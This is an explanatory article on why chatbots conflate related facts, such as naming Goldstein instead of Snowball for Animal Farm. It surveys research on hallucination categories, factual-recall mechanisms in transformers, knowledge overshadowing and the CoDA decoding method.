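# Factual confabulation in chatbots: how language models confuse related books and historical facts

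## What it means for a chatbot to confuse two books

Modern chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of text. These chatbots sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, an error usually called a hallucination. In one form, conflation, the model attributes a fact about one thing to a related thing. For example, it may place a character in the wrong novel by the same author, or a general in the wrong war. Readers can easily miss such errors because the name is real and only the book or war is wrong.

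*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models decline questions that have no proper answer, includes an example from OLMo 7B Instruct, a small open model. The model was asked when George Orwell wrote "The Adventures of Tom Sawyer", a novel by Mark Twain that came out in 1876. It did not correct the error, and replied that Orwell began the book in 1938 and finished it in 1939, just before the Second World War. It added that G. P. Putnam's Sons published the book in the United States on 12 June 1938, and Secker and Warburg in the United Kingdom on 6 July 1938. Both dates are in the year before the model said Orwell finished the book.

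Some of the details resemble those of a real book. Orwell wrote *Coming Up for Air* between 1938 and 1939, and Victor Gollancz published it on 12 June 1939. Secker & Warburg did publish Orwell, including both of his most famous novels. The model may have attached pieces of Orwell's career to Twain's title, or the matching day may be chance; one reply is not enough to tell. The exchange also does not show how often chatbots fail like this. In the main comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, OLMo was the weakest model at declining to answer, and they printed its replies to illustrate failure.

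### Two novels and a running question

Few readers would believe for long that Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, but *Animal Farm* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are easier to confuse because he wrote them within a few years of each other and drew on some of the same political history in both.

| | *Animal Farm* | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* |
|---|---|---|
| Author and publication | George Orwell, August 1945 | George Orwell, June 1949 |
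| Theme | A revolution that ends in dictatorship | Life under a totalitarian party |
| Period behind the story | The Russian Revolution and Stalin's rule | Stalinism, transplanted to Britain |
| Falsified past | The pigs secretly rewrite the farm's commandments | The Ministry of Truth rewrites old newspapers |
| Exiled scapegoat | Snowball | Emmanuel Goldstein |
| Setting | An English farm | London, in the superstate of Oceania |
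| Main characters | Napoleon, Snowball, Squealer, Boxer and other animals | Winston Smith, Julia, O'Brien |
| Form | A short animal fable | A full-length novel |

The two scapegoats, Snowball and Goldstein, are even more alike than the table shows. Both resemble Leon Trotsky, the revolutionary whom Stalin expelled from the Soviet Union in 1929 and then blamed for its troubles. Snowball is a boar who helps lead the revolt on the farm and plans a windmill, until his rival Napoleon uses dogs to drive him out. When a storm knocks the windmill down, Napoleon and his spokesman Squealer tell the other animals that Snowball is sabotaging the project. Goldstein is a former Party leader whose face is shown on the telescreens every day for the citizens of Oceania to hate. During Hate Week, the crowd blames him and his supporters for sabotage too.

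The exiled rival blamed for sabotage in *Animal Farm* is Snowball. A chatbot asked to name him might answer "Emmanuel Goldstein," who roughly fits the same description but belongs to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Only the book's title in the question distinguishes the two characters. This example is hypothetical, and was chosen because the books are so similar.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and the reply grows in this way until the model produces a signal to stop. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of many small steps:

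P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose, with invented figures, that after the question about *Animal Farm* a model gives a probability of 0.75 to the first token of "Snowball" and 0.2 to "Emmanuel". Software that always takes the most likely token will produce "Snowball" every time. Chatbots often pick tokens at random instead, in proportion to their probabilities, because this makes the writing more varied. About one reply in five then starts with "Emmanuel". "Goldstein" almost certainly follows, since the two names appear together in nearly every text about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and the next sentence may well explain that he leads the Brotherhood, that novel's underground movement. No step in this basic procedure compares the finished sentence with Orwell's book.

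The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. The model can predict text about Orwell well only if its weights capture a good deal about him. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without looking anything up. A model that relies on it alone is answering closed-book.

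The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. If the input includes a plot summary that names Snowball, the model becomes much more likely to write "Snowball", and the answer is grounded, meaning that a source supports it and the user can check that source. Retrieval helps only when the search finds the right page. A search for an exiled rival and sabotage might return an article on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which would introduce the confusion before the model starts its answer. Even with the right page, the model can give an answer that doesn't match it.

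How much a chatbot relies on its parametric knowledge depends on its job. In open-domain dialogue the user may raise any subject, so the designer cannot collect the relevant documents in advance. A task-focused system has either a limited job, such as booking theatre tickets, or a supplied source, such as a chapter that a teacher pastes in for it to summarise. A booking assistant can get the time of a stage version of *Animal Farm* wrong, but discussing the plot is not part of its job.

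### Conflation and its neighbours

Several other errors look much like conflation from the outside, and Orwell's books supply an example of each.

Invention is the easiest error to distinguish from confusing two books. If a chatbot adds a pig called Barnaby to *Animal Farm*, the name suits the farm but has no source in Orwell's novels. If it adds Goldstein instead, it has taken a character from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who appears in guides to Orwell. A reader who half remembers both books may find his name reassuringly familiar.

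An outdated fact was once correct. Orwell died in January 1950, and British copyright in his books lasted until the end of 2020. A model whose training text stopped before then might state that *Animal Farm* is still in copyright in Britain, which would match its sources but no longer be true.

When a chatbot accepts a false premise, the mistake begins with the user. If someone asks why Goldstein quarrelled with Napoleon over the windmill and the chatbot supplies a reason, it is elaborating on the user's conflation. The Tom Sawyer reply began as this kind of error, although the model itself added the dates and publishers that followed.

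Departing from a supplied text is a separate kind of error, because the statement can be true. In *Animal Farm*, a storm destroys the windmill, and later a neighbouring farmer, Frederick, and his men blow up the rebuilt one. Suppose a teacher pastes in only the chapter with the storm and asks for a summary, and the chatbot writes that Frederick's men blew up the windmill. That happens in the novel but not in the chapter, so it doesn't belong in the summary.

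One reply can contain more than one of these errors, so they are hard to count. It also matters whether a researcher is classifying the question or the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues call questions "stale" when they concern events recent enough that the training data may be out of date. One such question asked for the latest incumbent president anywhere to run for re-election and lose. OLMo's answer was "President Hillary Clinton", described as having lost her bid for re-election to Donald Trump in 2016. The question is a fair test of stale knowledge, but the answer was never true. Clinton did lose to Trump in 2016, and the model seems to have merged that defeat with the office she was seeking, so the error looks more like a conflation than an outdated fact.

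### Near misses in conversation

Researchers were sorting chatbot errors by how close they were to the truth before the current generation of models. In *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) trained GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, on conversations about films, music, sport and books. Each conversation was tied to a knowledge graph, which stores facts as subject, relation and object (*The Dark Knight*, directed by, Christopher Nolan). The researchers collected 200 replies under each of four settings for picking the next token, and human annotators marked the hallucinations and sorted them into eight categories. Between 21% and 37% of replies contained a hallucination, depending on the setting.

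Three of the categories are directly relevant to confusion between books. For each, the table pairs the example that the researchers wrote for the annotators' instructions with a made-up counterpart for the question about *Animal Farm*. In the researchers' examples, the user has asked who directed *The Dark Knight*.

| Error | Wrong director of *The Dark Knight* | Wrong exile in *Animal Farm* | Share of GPT-2 replies |
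|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but similar entity ("extrinsic-soft") | Steven Spielberg | Emmanuel Goldstein | 8.8–15.5% |
| Wrong and dissimilar entity ("extrinsic-hard") | Joe Biden | Lionel Messi | 3.5–9.8% |
| Entity repeated from the conversation ("intrinsic-repetitive") | *Batman Begins* | Napoleon, if the user has just mentioned him | 0.2–4% |

Naming a similar but wrong entity was the most common error under every setting and the hardest to catch. Das and colleagues made artificial errors of each type by swapping names in real conversations, then trained detectors to find them. They scored the detectors by F1, which measures both how well a detector catches errors and how well it avoids false alarms. A perfect score is 1. One detector scored 0.86 on replies with dissimilar names and 0.72 on replies with similar ones. Das and colleagues also have a category for errors that follow from an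 earlier error in the same conversation. For example, a chatbot that has wrongly put Goldstein on the farm might go on to discuss his quarrel with the pigs.

GPT-2 is outdated by 2026 standards, and its percentages can't be applied to current chatbots. The more interesting finding is that when GPT-2 got a name wrong, it usually named a similar entity. But calling two entities similar is a weaker claim than saying the model conflated them. Spielberg counts as similar to Nolan because both direct films, whether or not the rest of the sentence is true of any Spielberg film.

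In a smaller pilot study, *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) classified replies from BART, another older language model, and found "confusion of similar knowledge" in 6.5% of the annotated examples. Wrong entities, such as a mistaken time or place, were a separate class and made up another 9%. The paper's example of confusion is a reply calling Leonardo DiCaprio probably the best-known composer of classical music. Another annotator could reasonably decide that this reply is wrong but doesn't confuse similar things. The boundary between classes is partly a matter of judgement, so a figure for how often chatbots conflate things depends a good deal on who classified the replies.

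### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Researchers also disagree about what to call these errors. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) criticise three popular metaphors, hallucinating, confabulating and bullshitting, all of which borrow from the way people talk about human minds. They instead say that chatbots work by detecting probabilistic patterns in training data, which leaves them prone to factual mistakes.

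"Hallucination" is the most widely used of the three and perhaps the worst fit. In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, but a chatbot answering closed-book is not perceiving anything. Computer vision researchers had used the word in a positive sense in the 2000s, for adding plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. It now covers almost any false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, so it is useful as a general label but does little to explain the error.

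"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients who fill a gap in memory with a false account without intending to deceive. The term fits the Goldstein error better because that error is one of recall. Broadly, a chatbot confabulates when it makes a fluent false statement because its recall is incomplete or mistaken. Pantsar and Fabry's objection still applies, since the word suggests a patient who otherwise remembers normally.

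The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the word "bullshit" to "hallucination", using it in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. They argued this in a 2024 academic article and again, for general readers, in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that "hallucination" implies the system normally represents the world and has failed on this occasion. In their view, ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, and if it aims at anything, it aims to produce convincing humanlike text. They accept that it is therefore bullshitting "even when it says true things".

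Calling both "Snowball" and "Goldstein" bullshit describes the process behind the two answers but doesn't separate the right one from the wrong one, so the term is of limited use here. In *Output first*, a talk responding to Hicks and colleagues, Wyatt proposes dropping the Frankfurt-style account and judging language models by the quality of their output. This approach would distinguish the two answers without requiring anyone to decide first whether a program can care about truth. It seems the more practical starting point for working out why a chatbot named one exile instead of the other.

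Some researchers reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that vary from one sample to the next. This narrower use causes more trouble in practice than the argument over metaphors, because it changes which errors count. A model that is asked the same question ten times and names Goldstein, then Squealer, then Boxer is confabulating in this sense, but a model that wrongly names Goldstein all ten times is not. The distinction matters for detectors that use semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meanings of repeated answers vary, because ten identical wrong answers show no variation. Confusing two books can produce either pattern. With the invented probabilities above, Goldstein would appear in some samples and not others, but if training had given his name a probability of 0.98, it would appear in almost all of them.

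## How a language model recalls a fact about a book

Most modern chatbots run on a transformer, a type of neural network made of stacked layers. The model takes in text as tokens, each layer revises the numbers that represent them, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. Researchers who study factual recall usually give the model a sentence that stops just before the fact. For the running question, the sentence could be "In *Animal Farm*, the exiled rival blamed for sabotage is", which the model should complete with "Snowball". These researchers call *Animal Farm* the subject, "exiled rival blamed for sabotage" the relation and Snowball the attribute.

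The model starts by turning each token into a long list of numbers. This list is the token's hidden state, and every layer adds two updates to it:

new state = old state + attention update + MLP update

Attention carries information only from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. The MLP's weights can add information that the text doesn't contain. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position, here the word "is", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

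*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes recall as three steps. In the example, early layers first build a representation of the book at "Farm", the last token of the title. Attention brings in "Animal", since neither word identifies the novel alone, and MLPs add attributes that the weights associate with the book, perhaps Orwell, pigs, Napoleon and Snowball. Next, information about an exiled rival and sabotage reaches the prompt's final position. Finally, attention in later layers uses that information to select Snowball from the attributes at "Farm".

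At each token, the model can use only the text up to that point, so the attributes it adds at "Farm" don't depend on the words that follow. It has to add many attributes there and select one later. If the user puts the title last ("Who is the exiled rival blamed for sabotage in *Animal Farm*?"), the hidden state at the title can already reflect the request.

### Damaging and restoring a fact

The idea that recall begins at the subject's name came from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the same sentence three times, a method they call causal tracing. One of their sentences was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded every hidden state. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of "Space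 Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its value from the first run. They then compared the probabilities of the right answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(noisy)

indirect effect = P(noisy, one state restored) − P(noisy)

Suppose, with invented figures, that adding noise to the title cuts the probability of "Snowball" from 0.75 to 0.15, and that restoring one state at "Farm" raises it to 0.45. The total effect is 0.60 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring that state recovers half of the loss.

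Meng and colleagues measured these effects across 1,000 facts. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also found a strong effect at the end of the sentence, which they expected because the model is about to produce the answer there.

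They then edited facts by changing the weights of a single MLP layer, for example so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that editing one layer can reliably change the model's answer, but it doesn't prove that the layer had stored the original fact.

### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues studied how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the sentence. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence, which contains the relation, reduced the probability by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. The relation therefore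 seems to reach the final position before the attribute does.

To see what information the model had at the subject's position, the researchers converted the hidden state there into vocabulary scores, as if it were the output of the last layer. They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the upper layers, this share was close to 50%. Cancelling the updates from early MLPs reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling those from attention reduced it by less than 30%.

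Some of the tokens belonged to related subjects. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's list included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The hidden state at "Farm" might similarly contain information about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* before the model has processed any of the question. The Wikipedia measure could miss this mixing, because a paragraph comparing Orwell's two novels would make "Goldstein" count as an attribute of *Animal Farm*. Converting an intermediate state into words is also approximate, especially in early layers.

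For the last step, Geva and colleagues checked whether any single attention update to the final position ranked the model's eventual answer first. At least one did in 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences. The answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was about 1,000, so attention was selecting one attribute from a very large number of candidates, not just copying the most prominent token.

### What newer models changed

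Later researchers have confirmed the outline but found that the details vary between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tracing and blocking experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion weights. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT models and in most of Meta's Llama models. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention at the subject's last token often contributed more.

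One test by Choe and colleagues counts against their view that Qwen models store facts in attention. Holding the most influential attention layer of a small Qwen model at its noisy value removed only 8% of the restored effect, compared with 84% for the equivalent MLP layer. They argue that information can bypass a single blocked attention layer, so they trust a test that switches off five layers in a row. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence that Qwen models recall facts differently is stronger than the evidence that these models store facts in attention.

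In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) question whether a fact has a single location in a model. They took 2,000 sentences that Llama 3.1 8B completed correctly and another 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did, and searched for the layers that the subject's hidden state needed. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's hidden state through a few chosen layers and filled the others with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

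The necessary computation finished early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. It took several layers, and 33% of the Llama routes and 79% of the Qwen routes skipped at least one layer in between. For about 80% of the facts, a second set of layers could also produce the answer. Hochman and colleagues therefore call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Edits often work best at layers other than the ones causal tracing identifies, and the researchers suggest this is because an edit can succeed by changing any step the fact has to pass through. They couldn't establish whether a model uses its second route when nobody is interfering with it.

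The older account is still used as a simplification. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates recall with a single MLP, in a figure its author describes as idealised. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* offers a more detailed method. It replaces a model's MLPs with a component that is easier to interpret and graphs the individual steps behind an answer. The graph describes this replacement model, which only approximates the original.

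### Several weak signals

In almost a third of GPT-2's sentences, no single attention update ranked the answer first, possibly because the answer comes from several signals, none of which is enough alone. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found signals combining in this way in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using 106 short prompts about ten relations such as sports, countries and capital cities.

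Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Since every layer adds its updates to the hidden state, Chughtai and colleagues could estimate how much each head raised or lowered the score of a possible answer, and which words it drew on. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads drew mainly on the subject and promoted things linked to the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Others drew mainly on "country" and promoted many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject was. A third group drew on both. MLPs at the end of the prompt also promoted countries in general. "Italy" scored highest because all of these sources raised its score.

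The attention heads that draw on the subject aren't very selective. One head still promoted "basketball" when the prompt was about which country Michael Jordan is from. Plausible wrong answers also scored highly. For a prompt about Alan Turing's university, the model ranked Manchester first, Cambridge second and Edinburgh third. Turing had studied at Cambridge, so both his name and the request for a university support Cambridge as an answer.

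Chughtai and colleagues say the boundaries between their types of head are somewhat arbitrary, and they didn't measure how much each type matters overall. They found similar heads in several other small models.

### How Goldstein could win

If recall works by addition, a wrong answer can get the highest score when it fits most of the question. Suppose a user adds accurate background, so that the sentence reads "In *Animal Farm*, Orwell's fable about totalitarian rule, the exiled rival blamed for sabotage is". The scores below are made up, and I chose them to give "Snowball" and "Emmanuel" the same probabilities as in the earlier example.

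| Part of the sentence | Snowball | Emmanuel (Goldstein) | Napoleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orwell" | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| "totalitarian" | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| "exiled rival blamed for sabotage" | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| "*Animal Farm*" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Total score | 6.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Probability | 75% | 20% | 5% |

Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides by the sum of the results:

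P(Snowball) = e^6.5 / (e^6.5 + e^5.2 + e^3.8) ≈ 0.75

Napoleon is in the right book but doesn't fit the description. Goldstein fits the description slightly better than Snowball, and only the title counts against him. If the title's signal were half as strong, Snowball and Goldstein would tie at 48% each. Without that signal, Goldstein would lead 77% to 21%.

The user's added background is true, but it makes the error more likely. In this example, removing the "Orwell" and "totalitarian" rows raises Snowball's probability to 85% and lowers Goldstein's to 8%. Both words suit either novel, so they don't help identify the right one.

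The title's signal could be weak if one book was discussed much more often than the other in the training data. It could also be weak if the user named the book many messages ago and now calls it "the novel", so the model has to recover the title from that earlier message.

This table simplifies what a real model does. A real model scores its whole vocabulary, and the words in the sentence affect one another's hidden states before any head uses them. Chughtai and colleagues warn that their method of measuring each head's contribution may be misleading for longer texts, where a model can store information at the words in between.

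These experiments also studied successful recall, so using their results to explain conflation is an extrapolation, though a plausible one. Geva, Choe and Hochman and their colleagues kept only sentences that the model completed correctly, and Chughtai and colleagues required the right answer to be among the model's top ten predictions. The facts were simple too. A team at Google DeepMind studied only which sport an athlete plays, which is much simpler than the plot of a novel. The models were far smaller and less capable than the best chatbots of 2026, many of which write out some reasoning before they answer.

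### Telling one entity from another

A model can use the title *Animal Farm* to recall the right facts only if it represents the book differently from similar books. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well five models (GPT-2 and four from the Llama and Mistral families) distinguish individual people, places and organisations. They collected the hidden states for each entity's name across many sentences and tested whether those states formed a separate cluster.

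They measured purity, the share of hidden states in an entity's cluster that belong to that entity, and inverse purity, the share of the entity's hidden states that fall inside its cluster. The F1 score combines the two. Before measuring, they compressed the hidden states to 20 dimensions, because even random points look well separated in thousands of dimensions.

*Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a difficult name for two reasons. "1984" can mean the novel or the year, and the novel's title can be written in words or figures. The models' summary scores were between 0.8 and 0.9 on names with more than one meaning, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities with more than one name. Context made a large difference. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 by layer 8, where the model's representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state had separated.

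Sakata and colleagues then tested whether separation helps a model tell entities apart. They asked Llama-2 13B questions such as "Does X refer to San Diego or San Francisco?", replacing X with a hidden state taken from a sentence about one of the two cities. Across about 7,800 entities, the model chose correctly around 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on entities with better-separated states, but the correlation was only about 0.18.

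Good separation therefore only weakly predicts whether the model will choose the right entity. The test was also easier than the question about *Animal Farm* because it supplied both options and required no facts about them. A model could separate the two novels well and still name Goldstein because the rest of the question fits him better. The clustering test can also miss a confusion if one of the two entities isn't in the data.

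Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found more direct evidence that models represent individual entities. They searched seven models for single MLP neurons that responded consistently to one of 200 well-known names. The results were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, where reversing and amplifying the output of the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12 but hardly changed its score for Donald Trump. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 names in this model, but much less consistent in models from other families.

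In Yona and colleagues' appendix, a few related names have the same best-matching neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy. Facts about related entities could get mixed up at these neurons, but the researchers didn't test that, and the names in each pair also share a word, which might explain the match. The titles *Animal Farm* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* don't share a word, so a model that confuses them is more likely to do so because of what the books have in common than because of their titles.

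## Why a related fact can displace the right one

In the made-up scores for the running question, Goldstein scored almost as high as Snowball because he fits every part of the question except the title. The scores don't show why a model might give the title too little weight. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trace this kind of error partly to an imbalance in the training data. If one answer follows a familiar phrase much more often than another does, the model learns to favour the common answer and neglect the words that point to the rarer one. They call this knowledge overshadowing, and it can happen even if every sentence in the training data is true.

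Their opening example is a model that is asked for female researchers in deep learning and names Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. "Deep learning" has overshadowed "female". In the question about *Animal Farm*, the exile and the sabotage could overshadow the title, so that the answer would hardly change if the title were missing:

P(answer | exile, sabotage, *Animal Farm*) ≈ P(answer | exile, sabotage)

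An error by a larger model looks even more like a mix-up between two books. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". Its answer was Kaplan, who is known for a different paper on scaling laws.

### Popularity, length and the relative hallucination rate

The 2025 paper makes overshadowing measurable by comparing two groups of training statements that share most of their words but lead to different answers.

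Relative popularity, P, is the number of statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rarer one. If the training data contained five statements naming Goldstein as the exiled rival in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for every one naming Snowball as the exiled rival in *Animal Farm*, P would be 5. Nobody has published such a count for Orwell, and the statements about Snowball may well be more common. In that case, the theory would predict the opposite mistake, with Snowball turning up in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

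Relative length, L, compares the whole prompt with the part that distinguishes the two cases:

L = (shared tokens + distinctive tokens) / distinctive tokens

The question "Who is the exiled rival blamed for the sabotage in *Animal Farm*?" has 12 words, and only the two words of the title distinguish it from a question about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If we count words instead of tokens, L = 12/2 = 6. Adding "Orwell's book about totalitarian rule" raises the number of shared words from 10 to 15, so L rises to 17/2 = 8.5.

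The relative hallucination rate, R, needs two measurements. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives the same answer when the rarer one is right. Then:

R = HR / RR

Suppose a model names Goldstein in 80% of its answers about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and in 20% of its answers about *Animal Farm*. The ratio of the second rate to the first, R, is 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. R is divided by the first rate because a model can't wrongly reuse an answer it never learned.

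Zhang and colleagues found that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of P, of L and of the model's size S, measured by its number of weights:

R(P) = α log(P/Pc)

R(L) = β log(L/Lc)

R(S) = γ log(S/Sc)

The constants come from fitting the formulas to experiments. Pc, Lc and Sc are the points at which the predicted rate is zero. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, whether the ratio goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The user's extra words about totalitarian rule multiply L by about 1.4, so they would add roughly half as much to R as doubling L would. The formulas can only hold over a limited range, since R has to level off once the model gives the common answer every time.

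### Experiments with made-up facts

Ordinary text can express a fact in so many ways that counting every version is impractical. Zhang and colleagues therefore built statements from random tokens, which let them set P and L exactly. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on these statements. In some runs they varied P from 2 to 100 with L fixed at 5, and in others they varied L from 1 to 100 with P fixed at 5.

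They then checked whether the law fitted to random tokens also worked for English by fine-tuning existing models (training them further) on artificial facts, such as the time and place of events. The law's predictions differed from the measured rates by 8% on average, so a typical miss would be predicting 54% when the true figure was 50%. In the 2024 experiments, when Llama-2 7B learned where artificial events took place, R rose from 51% at a popularity ratio of 10 to 74% at a ratio of 100.

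These are large effects, but some of the tasks are only loosely related to confusing two books. In one training set for the location task, five unrelated events have the answer "Dubai" and a sixth has "Istanbul". A model that answers "Dubai" for the sixth may simply have learned a default answer. Goldstein isn't a default answer to questions about novels, so he could displace Snowball only because of a more specific resemblance. The direction of the law probably carries over to the Orwell example, but its fitted constants don't.

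There is also some evidence from ordinary training data. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo 7B, whose developers published its training text. When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. In the training text, they counted 11,365 mentions matching the positive version of the condition and 7,265 matching the negative version, a ratio of only about 1.6. The negative version was not rare, which suggests that overshadowing is not just a shortage of information about rare things. However, this was one of a handful of chosen prompts, which don't show how often the error occurs.

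Other work suggests that how often a fact appears in the training data is not enough to predict whether a model will remember it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost during training. The model learned some facts that appeared no more than ten times and forgot some that appeared over a thousand times. The paper suggests that the timing of a fact's first appearance in training may also matter.

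Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as a side effect of generalisation. A model that has seen a pattern in many sentences learns to extend it to new cases, including cases where it doesn't apply. To test this, they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually improves generalisation, and the hallucination rate went up. They also derived a mathematical bound showing that the common facts should generalise better as P and L grow. The bound covers only the common facts, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the model must do worse on rarer ones.

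### Restoring the neglected words

If the model underuses the title, software can try to increase the title's influence. Zhang and colleagues designed a method called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge) that does this while the model answers, without further training.

CoDA hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. This comparison identifies tokens that have too little influence on the answer. CoDA then scores each plausible next token by how much the hidden text helps it:

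score = log P(token | full prompt) − log P(token | prompt with text hidden)

A token counts as plausible if it is at least 1% as likely as the most likely token. Tokens that are plausible only with the full prompt receive a separate adjustment.

The earlier scores for the running question show what the subtraction does. When the title's signal was half its normal strength, Snowball and Goldstein tied. Treating the title as a single unit and hiding it gives the following results:

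| First token | Full question | Title hidden | CoDA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowball | 48.4% | 21.1% | 0.83 |
| Emmanuel (Goldstein) | 48.4% | 77.5% | −0.47 |
| Napoleon | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.83 |

Goldstein drops out because the title makes him less likely. But Napoleon now ties with Snowball, even though he isn't an exile, because the subtraction cancels everything the rest of the question contributed, including the description that counted against Napoleon. In this simplified example, emphasising the title weakens the effect of the description.

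CoDA's reported gains over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, are substantial. On a task that asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, CoDA raised Llama-2 7B's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9%. On NQ-Swap, where the model has to follow a passage containing an altered fact, the same model's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. Mistral 7B improved from 21.6% to 49.5% on the random-token statements. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by about two percentage points or less, some up and some down.

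Even with CoDA, Llama failed on nearly three-quarters of the NQ-Swap questions. The tests mostly measure whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt conflicts with a familiar pattern, and none includes a factual question about one of two similar books. A developer could build CoDA into a chatbot, but an ordinary user can't apply it because it requires access to the model's probabilities.

### The key-task model

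R measures how often the wrong answer appears, but not whether the model had also learned the right one. A chatbot that answers "Goldstein" may have learned little about *Animal Farm*, or it may have learned a lot about both books and failed to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish these possibilities.

Hu and colleagues' key-task model describes an answer as the result of two hidden steps. The language model first picks out a key, a feature of the prompt that suggests what the question is about. It then retrieves a task, the relation or procedure it associates with that key. In their example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, but distance is the wrong key here because the user needs to bring the car.

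A model can give some weight to several keys and tasks at once. For a prompt z, key k, task t and answer y, the probability of an answer is the sum over every combination:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z; k, t)

Now suppose the user asks, "Is the exiled rival in *Animal Farm* Snowball or Goldstein?" The two candidates are the keys. Call the right combination k\*, t\* and its answer y\*. Call the competing combination ks, ts and its answer ys, and let it be the more common of the two in the training data. Writing π(k, t) for how often a key and task occur together in training, the theorem is:

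P(ys | z) / P(y\* | z) ≳ [π(ks, ts) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(ys | z; ks, ts) / P(y\* | z; k\*, t\*)] ≳ 1

The symbol ≳ means "at least roughly". The odds in favour of the wrong answer are at least roughly the product of two ratios. The first is how much more common the wrong combination was in training than the right one, and the second is how much more reliably the wrong combination leads to its own answer. If the Goldstein combination is three times as common and both are equally reliable, the odds favour Goldstein over Snowball by at least roughly 75% to 25%.

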